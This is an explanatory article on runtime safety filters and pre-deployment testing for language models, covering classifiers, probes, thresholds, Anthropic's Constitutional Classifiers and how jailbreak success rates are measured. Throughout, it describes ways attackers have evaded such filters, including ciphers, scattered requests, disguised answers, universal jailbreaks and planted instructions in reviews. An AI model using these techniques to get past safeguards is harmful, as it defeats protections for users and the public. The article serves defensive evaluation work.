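# Runtime Filters and Pre-Deployment Testing for Language Models: What Blocking Rates Show About Robustness

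## Filters, static tests and dynamic tests

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. The same knowledge can help a chemistry student or a poisoner, so developers try to keep their assistants from giving certain kinds of help. Before release, they test the model with requests it should refuse. After release, they use runtime filters to check the text going into and out of the model and block it if necessary. These filters are classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful.

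A blocking rate is the share of a stated set of attack attempts that a filter or a whole system stops. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result, or the share of the attackers' goals that are achieved. Developers also track the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks, because a filter that stopped everything would have a perfect blocking rate but be useless. Readers often take a high blocking rate as a measure of robustness, meaning how well the system would withstand a determined attacker. Whether this is justified depends on the kind of test and on which part of the system the testers measured.

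### From request to answer

Suppose a bookshop's website has an assistant that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. An input filter first checks each customer's question and blocks any that ask for an ending. Questions that pass go to the model, which the developer has trained to decline requests for endings. An output filter then checks the model's answer for endings before the customer sees it, even if the question seemed innocent.

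*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar chain of an input layer, a model layer and an output layer, with early rejection, so a request that fails one check goes no further. The input layer also cleans the text before the model reads it by removing stray characters, making capitalisation consistent and correcting obvious typing errors. This matters because some known attacks consist of little more than odd spelling or capitalisation.

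Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a working system of this type, in which one classifier checks Claude's inputs and another checks its outputs. Anthropic wrote a list of principles that separates allowed from forbidden content (for example, allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas) and used Claude to generate the classifiers' training examples. Such measures are called misuse safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines them as technical interventions by developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

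Four terms recur in writing about these systems, and the bookshop can illustrate each of them.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. The bookshop's developer shows the model thousands of questions about endings, each with a polite refusal, until it also declines new questions about endings. Anthropic trains Claude in this way to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons.

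A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a system to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. For example, a bookshop's assistant might refuse to tell a customer who the murderer is in a novel, but write the confession scene when he asks for a school play based on the last chapter. If the school-play request works for nearly every novel in the shop, he has found a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain.

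Prompt injection involves a third party. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to summarise readers' reviews of a novel, when one review contains a hidden instruction to praise a different book that the reviewer wrote. The assistant follows the instruction, and the customer gets an advertisement instead of a summary.

Red teaming is an organised attempt, by people or programs, to break a system to find its flaws. Before the assistant goes live, the bookshop pays ten people to spend a weekend trying to get it to reveal how books end, and keeps a list of what worked.

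Writers do not all use "prompt injection" in quite the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. According to the OECD's summary of the document, its categories for systems that generate text include both direct and indirect prompt injection. "Indirect" fits the reviewer's trick, because the instruction arrives inside material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Other writers use "prompt injection" for things that users type themselves, and Anthropic lists it among the jailbreaking strategies that worked against its own system. Here the term covers only instructions hidden in material that the model reads.

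### What the words mean in software security

The terms "static" and "dynamic" are older than language models, as is the idea of using a filter to protect a faulty program. Software engineers use the terms for two ways of checking a program. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for NIST after an executive order on cybersecurity called for minimum testing standards, explains the distinction. In static analysis, a scanner examines the code without running it, much as a human reviewer would, and may check whether any input at all would make the program fail. Dynamic testing runs the program on many test cases and examines the output.

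Static scanners raise false alarms, and they usually cannot tell whether an attacker could exploit a weakness they find. A dynamic test produces few false alarms because the tester has seen the failure happen, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Trying every input is impossible unless the program accepts a very small range of them. Static analysis partly fills that gap because, according to IEEE's *Static Analysis*, it reasons about all possible executions of a program, while a test observes one.

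Dynamic testing takes several forms. Regression tests check that a fixed bug has not returned. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to find crashes. In penetration testing, people simulate attackers and try to defeat a system's security features, usually under agreed constraints. Red teaming of language models most resembles penetration testing.

None of these methods protects a program that is already running. Web developers use a web application firewall for that. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, defines one in *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) as a point between a web application and the user's end of the connection where a security policy takes effect. The firewall should inspect what goes into the application and allow it, block it or raise an alert, and it should also inspect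 what comes out to prevent data leaks. Input and output filters occupy the same two positions around a language model.

According to OWASP's *Best Practices*, a guide from a non-profit group for web security, such a firewall does not depend technically on the application behind it. An operator can therefore use one to protect a program that nobody has repaired. Doing this on purpose is called virtual patching, which OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* defines as detecting and blocking attempts to exploit a known flaw without changing the flawed code. A virtual patch works only on traffic that passes through the firewall, and only against variants of the attack that match its rules.

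Finding a flaw and stopping its use are thus separate jobs. Under the payment-card standard, a company may either assess its application for vulnerabilities or install a firewall, though the PCI Security Standards Council calls using both ideal. In the council's view, an assessment can protect at least as well as a firewall if the company corrects the flaws it finds before the public can reach the application. A firewall does not remove the need for secure development. As evidence, an assessment gives a list of flaws, while a firewall test gives a count of blocked attacks. OWASP warns that blocking one attack string does not establish complete protection, because small changes to the string can evade a rule.

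### Where the comparison fails

A runtime filter is fairly similar to a web firewall and shares some of its weaknesses. A web firewall cannot inspect encrypted traffic unless something decrypts it first. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its filtered system in February 2025, ciphers and other encodings were among the most successful ways around the output classifier. Web firewalls also block harmless content that merely looks unusual, such as text in foreign character sets, until someone tunes them. The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers similarly refused too many harmless questions.

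A web firewall has an advantage over a chat assistant's filter because its operator can often define valid input and reject everything else. In OWASP's example, a rule for a field that should hold a whole number can admit only digits. No comparable rule exists for a chat assistant, which has to accept any sentence in any language, so its filter has to recognise harmful requests among an unlimited variety of harmless ones. OWASP notes that, for web rules, lists of forbidden patterns are quicker to write than lists of permitted ones but easier to evade.

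Static analysis has no counterpart for language models. Black and colleagues define source code as software in the plain text in which someone first entered it, for example as human-readable characters. A programmer can find the line that checks a password and see that the check is wrong. A language model's behaviour is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and no line of them contains the rule about detective novels. Researchers can study a model's internal activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer, and some filters use them. But no tool can scan the weights and list the requests that the model will wrongly answer. Black and colleagues place neural networks among the kinds of software that need specialised testing beyond the minimum they set out.

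Testers of ordinary software can also measure how much of the code their tests run, but this measure is of little use for language models. The NIST guidelines recommend covering at least 80% of statements, and caution that even very high coverage guarantees little. The code that runs a language model is short compared with the model's range of behaviour. A single prompt runs most of that code, so a tester could reach 80% coverage with it and still know almost nothing about how the model would respond to other prompts.

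A "static test" of a language model therefore has to involve running the model. Testers give the system a fixed set of prompts, chosen without regard to how it responds, and count the results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for instance, tested ten guardrail models, which are language models that serve as filters, on 1,445 prompts. It counted a verdict as correct if the model refused a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one. It also checked for a failure in which a guardrail model, asked only to classify a prompt, produced substantive content instead.

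In a dynamic test, each attempt depends on how the system answered the previous one. The customer who brought up the school play after a refusal was running a dynamic test. An adaptive attack is a dynamic attack designed for the particular defence under test. A software engineer would call both static and dynamic tests of a model "dynamic testing", because both run the program. The closest precedent for the narrower meaning used here is the web application scanner, which can try variations of an input that caused a suspicious response.

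### Model robustness and system robustness

Testers also need to state what they are testing. Model robustness is how well the model resists attack with its filters switched off, and system robustness is how well the model and all its filters resist attack together. Anthropic measured both with a static test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which included attacks designed to get around classifiers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without filters and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place.

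The model by itself stopped 14 of every 100 attempts, and adding the classifiers stopped roughly 82 more. A reader who saw only the second result, a blocking rate above 95%, might credit the model with a resistance that it did not have. This matters wherever someone can reach the model by a route that the filters do not cover, because the relevant figure there is the 86% of attempts that the model did not stop by itself.

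A tester also cannot work out the strength of a system from separate tests of its parts. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses only 1%, but if both miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that researchers normally evaluate each safeguard alone, while practical guidance recommends stacking them on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. The same paper cites McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another. Their result shows that an attacker need not break every layer at once, though it does not show how often such attacks succeed in general.

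Anthropic's public demonstration shows that a system with a high blocking rate can still fail seriously. The company asked participants to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some 339 people got past at least one question, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier than they would have been in ordinary use, because participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week when it could normally have updated them. Still, the successful technique existed, and a static test published on the day the demonstration opened had put the blocking rate for such a system above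 95%.

If a system blocks 95% or 99% of attacks, the few that succeed may be scattered cases that no attacker could repeat at will, or they may come from one method that works nearly every time. The blocking rate can be the same in both cases, so it is not enough to distinguish them.

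## How runtime filters decide what to block

Most runtime filters give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that should rise with the likelihood of harm. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. A blocking rate therefore depends on both the quality of the classifier and the operator's choice of threshold.

### From score to decision

Suppose the bookshop's input filter scores eight messages, of which four are ordinary questions and four are attempts to get the ending of a detective novel. The scores below are invented.

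| Customer's message | Attempt to get an ending? | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have it in paperback? | No | 0.02 | allow | allow |
| Is it suitable for a twelve-year-old? | No | 0.15 | allow | allow |
| Is there a sequel? | No | 0.46 | block | allow |
| Which of her novels has the best twist? | No | 0.63 | block | allow |
| Write a school play of the last chapter | Yes | 0.52 | block | allow |
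| Translate the last page into French | Yes | 0.71 | block | allow |
| Was it the doctor who did it? | Yes | 0.88 | block | block |
| Who is the murderer? | Yes | 0.97 | block | block |

At a threshold of 0.40, the filter stops all four attempts, a blocking rate of 100%, but also turns away two of the four ordinary customers. With the same classifier and a threshold of 0.80, it turns away no ordinary customers but misses two attempts, so the blocking rate falls to 50%. No threshold gets all eight messages right, because the question about twists scores higher than the request for a school play. To fix that, the developer would have to retrain the classifier to reverse the order of those two scores.

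Anthropic set the thresholds for its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers by first deciding how many false positives it would accept. It then tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The filters could raise the false positive rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The limit was 5% for single questions from WildChat and for OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests for needless refusals. An earlier prototype, for which the developers had put robustness first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

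A threshold that catches one family of attacks may let another through. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) compared seven lightweight classifiers and found that detection patterns differed between families of attack, so it proposes thresholds that adapt to the attack.

Some filters return a category instead of a score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of filters that label content as safe, unsafe or controversial. The surrounding software then determines whether to interrupt the conversation, so a homework site could block controversial material while a debating forum allowed it.

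### Detectors, moderators and probes

The separate filters that need the least compute are small models that do one narrow classification task. Meta's Prompt Guard, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, has 86 million weights, while a chat model has billions. It labels text as a direct jailbreak, an indirect prompt injection or neither. Meta made it by fine-tuning an existing small model, which means training it further on examples of this task.

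Meta found that Prompt Guard performed well on kinds of data that were not in its training set, but other researchers had trouble with its labels. In manual tests for *PromptShield* (2025), Prompt Guard classified the message "hello!" as an injection, so an operator who blocked everything with that label would have blocked harmless greetings. Meta's developers explained that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what the researchers meant by prompt injection, so the researchers used that label instead.

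*Reflex-Guard* uses another method that needs little computation. It converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, and passes the list to a simple classifier. The filter runs on the operator's own machines, which keeps it fast and avoids sending prompts to an outside service.

A larger language model can also act as a moderator. In the simplest setup, an operator instructs a general-purpose model to judge a text and reply with a fixed word or number. For comparison with its own detector, *PromptShield* gave Llama models a definition of prompt injection and told them to answer 1 if they detected an injection and 0 otherwise. The generative version of Qwen3Guard gives more detail. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), which used it to grade Arabic language models, it returns a safety label, a category of harm and, when judging an answer, whether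 the model refused. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text to classify, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Developers can change what it blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Reasoning takes time, and OpenAI recommends the model for cases where a good explanation matters more than a quick answer.

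Operators can combine the two types. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source system for protecting AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), pairs a newer version of Prompt Guard with a language model. Prompt Guard checks incoming text for injections, and the language model checks the agent's written reasoning for signs that an injection has already influenced it.

Filters also differ in how much of a conversation they check. Input and output classifiers each check one side of an exchange, while an exchange classifier checks the reply together with the message that prompted it. If a customer asks "Was it the doctor who did it?" and the assistant replies "Yes", the reply is harmless on its own. A filter can detect that it gives away the story's ending only if it also has the question.

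A filter on answers can wait for the full text or score the text as the model writes it. Chat assistants usually show their answers word by word, so a filter that waits either delays the answer or acts after the user has read it. A streaming filter gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word). In its tests, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counted an exchange as unsafe if a streaming filter triggered at any point. Under this rule, a long answer gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm. If it raised one on one token in 10,000, and the false alarms were independent, it would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless answers of 1,000 tokens.

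All the filters described so far are separate programs that process the text again. A probe instead uses the internal activations that the chat model has already computed while writing its answer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. A standard function converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation. Anthropic calculated that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate filter would take about 8 billion.

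Google has tried using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) confirms that probes cost far less than language models used as monitors, but also finds that they are fragile when real inputs differ from the training examples. Probes trained on short texts failed on very long ones. Training on long texts helped, but was more than ten times as expensive for similar results. The probes still failed on some jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

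### Constitutional Classifiers, January 2025

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were fine-tuned language models that learned from the company's written rules, called a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, making or weaponising the chemicals that an international treaty restricts most tightly.

The list of harmless topics is much longer. It includes school chemistry, cooking and workout plans, but also counterfeiting money and running phishing scams. Anthropic does not consider those crimes harmless, but other safeguards have to deal with them. This filter is meant only to recognise chemical weapons, and it would be worse at that if it reacted to every kind of wrongdoing.

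To turn the rules into training examples, Anthropic used a version of Claude that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. This model wrote questions for every category on both lists, then answered them. A second model removed accidental refusals. The developers then translated the examples, paraphrased them and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise disguised forbidden content. They also added ordinary harmless questions and answers from outside contractors.

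The developers also had a model invent new attacks, and the resulting data improved the prototype. They left this data out of the later chemical-weapons version because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden ones and interfered with training.

Including examples from the harmless list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, probably because of how Anthropic set its thresholds. Once the classifier gave ordinary chemistry questions lower scores, the developers could lower the threshold to catch more attacks without exceeding their limits on false positives.

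The input classifier receives the user's text inside a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished verdict. It then predicts how the verdict continues, which is the kind of prediction language models learn in pretraining. Anthropic also trained it to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, regardless of the coded message's content, because the output classifier would have trouble with an answer in that code.

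Anthropic's output classifier uses a small added layer to produce a score after every token, rather than writing a verdict. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part generated so far, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. Written verdicts were more accurate for both inputs and outputs in Anthropic's tests, but the developers chose scores for outputs because scoring made streaming simpler.

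Training followed the same logic. At first, the developers compared the score at each token with the correct label for the whole text. Over the course of training they gradually replaced that score with the highest score up to that point:

p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

During use, the highest score determines whether the system stops, because it cannot take back a decision to stop. Training on the highest score from the start would have made training unstable, so its weight, ω, rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

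A streaming filter can also stop an answer too late. To check this, Anthropic cut off the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them. In 117 cases the visible part already contained harmful information. During tests of the prototype, an error in the surrounding software also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

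Anthropic compared its finished pair of filters, fine-tuned from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it prompted to act as a moderator. It tried the larger model with no examples, with 32 examples and with time to reason. The fine-tuned pair stopped more attacks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. A small model with the right training can thus outperform a larger one that is only prompted, but changing its rules requires new examples and another round of training.

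### The January 2026 successor

The 2025 system checked the question and the answer with separate classifiers, and neither classifier saw both. Further attacks exploited this separation in two ways. In reconstruction attacks, the user scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking material and had the model reassemble it. In output obfuscation, the user got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without the question.

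Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, that share fell to 32% and 49%. Anthropic found little reassurance in this, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

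Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the user's message and then checks the growing answer together with that message. Anthropic did not need to train a special model for this, because its existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the change cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. It also increased computation by 50%, because the larger model that checked inputs now had to check answers too, which the 2025 design had left to a smaller model.

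To use less compute, the company arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier needs a low threshold because any attack it misses never reaches the large one. A low threshold is acceptable because a false alarm only leads to a second check. The developers set the threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections, and at that setting the small classifier passed on about 10% of traffic.

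OpenAI also uses two tiers to filter dangerous biology content, but its first tier only checks whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's activations takes over the first stage. It screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, a separate model built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the system combines both opinions:

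final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × external classifier

The values in this sum are the raw ones, before the conversion to a scale from 0 to 1.

The probe has to score unfinished answers, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Anthropic therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Training then barely penalises a low score for the harmless beginning, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm. Anthropic also averaged the probe's raw values over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

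Combining the probe with an external classifier works better than using either alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two external classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the pair let through fewer attacks than the probe alone, the external classifier alone or two external classifiers together. The developers chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they tested it on, which tends to make results look better than they are. The effect here is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well.

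Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to evade, since an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activations. But Anthropic's comparison used recorded attacks of at most 20,000 tokens, so it does not show how well the probe works on the much longer inputs on which Google's probes failed. Anthropic did later have people attack the complete system.

Other developers have also adopted probes, which are classifiers that run on a model's activations. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added probes to detect misuse for cyberattacks, alongside trained refusals and checks after the fact.

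### What the filters cost to run

Anthropic estimated that its 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It based the estimate on its prices per token and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. The average input, including the earlier conversation, was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so about 97% of the text the classifiers processed was input that Claude had already processed. A probe avoids most of this cost because it reuses the results of Claude's processing.

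For the successor, Anthropic rebuilt the 2025 design with other models and set its cost at 100. The costs below include only the filters.

| Design | Relative cost of the filters |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design, rebuilt) | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 |

Two abstracts of this work, both by Anthropic, report different compute savings over the exchange classifier because they describe different systems. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports a 5.4-fold reduction for the cascade without a probe. The abstract in the conference proceedings reports a 40-fold reduction for the final system. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the rebuilt 2025 design.

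The first saving came from both the cascade and a newer version of the large classifier, which ran on more efficient software and by itself cut compute to a third. The probe's contribution is easier to isolate. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33, and sending 10% of traffic to the large one adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43. If a probe that uses almost no compute replaces the small classifier and sends 5.5% of traffic to the large one, the total is 0.055, or about an eighth as much.

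The paper also reports a 100-fold saving from using a probe cascade instead of running the external classifier on every exchange, based on an experiment on the recorded attacks.

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running a chat model if it were applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. This estimate, rather than any of the ratios above, is the one to compare with the 23.7% from 2025, although the two estimates concern different chat models.

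### The safety margin

A developer that worries more about missing attacks than annoying users can set its filter to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests the safety margin. The company made the margin much larger than before for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026 with advanced skills in cybersecurity and biology.

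Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network to test it, are everyday work for security professionals but closely resemble real attacks. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other widely available models can also find, mostly serve defence. Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates. Fable 5's classifiers should block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. As a safety margin, they also block much of the low-risk group and some benign requests.

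In the bookshop example, a lower threshold leaves a margin that protects against jailbreaks. The school play, the lowest-scoring attempt to get an ending, scores 0.52. With a threshold of 0.50, a rewording that lowered the score by 0.03 would get it through. With a threshold of 0.40, the customer would have to lower the score by more than 0.12. But the lower threshold would also block the customer who asks a harmless question about a sequel, which scores 0.46.

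Because of the margin, a successful jailbreak may reach only a task that the developer never considered dangerous. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor because they reached the margin or ambiguous requests but not the core harmful behaviour. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the result depends on where it draws the line between harmless and harmful tasks.

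Developers can shrink a margin by raising the threshold, but this also lets through any harmful request that scores just above the old threshold. Anthropic chose to retrain Fable 5's biology filter, which blocked almost all questions about biology at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company first rewrote the rules to describe exempt benign uses in more detail and produced new training examples. In the company's tests, the new version reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the classifier would still generally react to harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no figure for how often.

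### After a block

The simplest response to a flagged request is a refusal. If the filter reacts while the model is answering, the answer stops partway through. A system can also reroute the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the arrangement as of autumn 2026. Blocked requests about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer.

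If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model. Rerouting is off by default for companies that build their own products on Claude. Unless they set it up, their software receives only a signal that the model has stopped.

Rerouting a blocked request to a less capable model makes a false positive less disruptive, because a student with an innocent question can still get an answer. This makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate. The less capable model has its own filters, though, and they may block the request again.

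Fable 5's filters check files, search results and material the assistant remembers from earlier conversations, as well as what the user types, so a web page can trigger a block even when the user has typed nothing suspicious. A user who switches back to Fable 5 may be blocked again because the flagged material is still in the conversation.

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those about biology. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters, since an attacker who tries thousands of variations on a biology question pays for each blocked attempt. Anthropic limits the charges to the categories in which its filters produce the fewest false alarms.

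## What a blocking rate counts

A filter can block or miss a harmful request, and block or allow a harmless one. Developers calculate most of their percentages from the counts of these four outcomes.

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Harmless request | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

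false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. If all the harmful requests are attack attempts, this rate equals the filter's blocking rate. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. With its threshold at 0.40, the bookshop's filter had a true positive rate of 100% (4/4), a false positive rate of 50% (2/4), and a precision of 67% (4/6).

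Testers of a whole system usually count the attempts that succeed:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

blocking rate = stopped attempts / all attempts

The success rate and the blocking rate add up to 100% only if every failed attempt counts as blocked. Anthropic counted this way when it described a success rate of 4.4% as more than 95% of attempts refused. But an attempt can also fail when nothing blocks it. Anthropic tried a sample of prompts from a bounty programme, in which outsiders had attacked its prototype for money, on a version of Claude that it had not trained to refuse. Only about 16% obtained a sufficiently detailed answer, probably because rewording the questions to get past the filters had changed their meaning. If every failure counted as a block, this unprotected model would have a blocking rate of about 84%.

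With ordinary refusal training, the success rate on the same prompts was about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The filters' contribution is therefore the drop from 14% to 0.5%. Reporting a blocking rate of 99.5% would also credit the filters with attempts that would have failed without them.

### Attempts, techniques and goals

Suppose an attacker wants the endings of ten novels and has five techniques. He tries each technique once on each novel, on a day when the bookshop's assistant also receives 10,000 ordinary messages. He gets eight endings with the school-play request and none with the other four techniques.

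| What the tester counts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Techniques that ever work | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Novels whose ending he learns | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| All messages that day | 8 of 10,050 | 0.08% |

If the attacker added 100 useless techniques, he would make 1,000 more attempts and his success rate per attempt would fall below 1%, but he would still know eight endings. A tester can therefore raise a blocking rate by adding weak attacks to the test, without changing the system.

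The results of Anthropic's public demonstration also depend on whether one counts people or questions. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, four (0.03%) got past all eight questions. The success rate by question was 100%, because attackers got a detailed answer to each of the eight. The count by question is more relevant for information that is dangerous once it is out.

Published attack success rates usually count goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term suggests a share of attacks, while most jailbreak studies report the share of forbidden requests that an attacker gets answered. The studies differ in how many tries they allow per request. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, researchers reported 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one on the same model. Their method collected 392 answers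 to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the established method had a single answer. If just 1% of a model's answers to some request are harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The difference between 89% and 31% may thus come largely from the extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how large this effect can be without any jailbreak technique. An earlier study gave 160 plain requests to the model Llama 2 7B, took one answer to each, and reported a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 answers to each request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They also used a slightly different judge and a setting that makes answers more random, so the extra tries may not explain the whole increase.

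### Sampling error in Anthropic's 2025 test

In Anthropic's automated test of about 10,000 prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n independent trials is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.044 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.4 percentage points, so the success rate lies between 4.0% and 4.8%. Anthropic's paper describes the attempts behind this result as held out, meaning that they used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. It gives the size of the held-out set as 5,681, which would widen the margin to 0.5 points. Sampling error cannot explain a fall from 86% in either case.

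This margin describes how much the result would vary if Anthropic generated more prompts in the same way. It does not account for the choice of method. Anthropic combined published jailbreaks, attacks from its own testing, ciphers, translations and rewordings, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. It then discarded prompts that did not work on a model without refusal training.

The last step had a large effect on the starting figure. These prompts worked 86% of the time on Claude with refusal training but no filters, while prompts from the bounty programme, which Anthropic had not selected in this way, worked only about 14% of the time. Counting only prompts that work on an unprotected model removes most of this difference. About 16% of the bounty prompts did, and 14% is 88% of 16%, close to the 86% in the automated test. The two tests used different questions and grading rules,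 so the close match may be partly luck, but the same model could plausibly have produced both figures.

The margin also assumes independent attempts, although thousands of them sought answers to the same ten questions. Some questions are much harder to get answered than others. In the bounty programme, four reports of successful jailbreaks included an adequate answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included one to the easiest. If the 10,000 attempts were evenly divided among the questions and outcomes for the same question had a correlation of just 0.01, the margin would be about 1.3 points instead of 0.4. A different set of ten questions could change the result by more than that.

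The blocking rate is probably also somewhat too high if the jailbreaks that Anthropic used to set its thresholds included the test prompts.

No single technique in the automated test obtained answers to all ten questions, so a count of universal jailbreaks would have been zero. A participant in the public demonstration found one within a week. That person could try approaches that Anthropic's prompt generator had not, and a margin of error calculated from the generated prompts could not have accounted for them.

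### When no attack succeeds

If none of a tester's attempts succeeds, the formula above gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A different calculation gives an upper limit. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

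By the rule of three, if 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%. If 10,000 attempts all fail, it is probably below 0.03%, though a million more attempts of the same kind could still include up to 300 successes.

The limit applies only to attempts "of the same kind", meaning those drawn independently from the same source as the attempts in the test. Ten thousand rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a few dozen different requests. Real attackers also do not draw prompts at random. If one prompt in 100,000 is a universal jailbreak, a tester who draws 10,000 at random has a 90% chance of missing it, while an attacker who has found it can use it every time.

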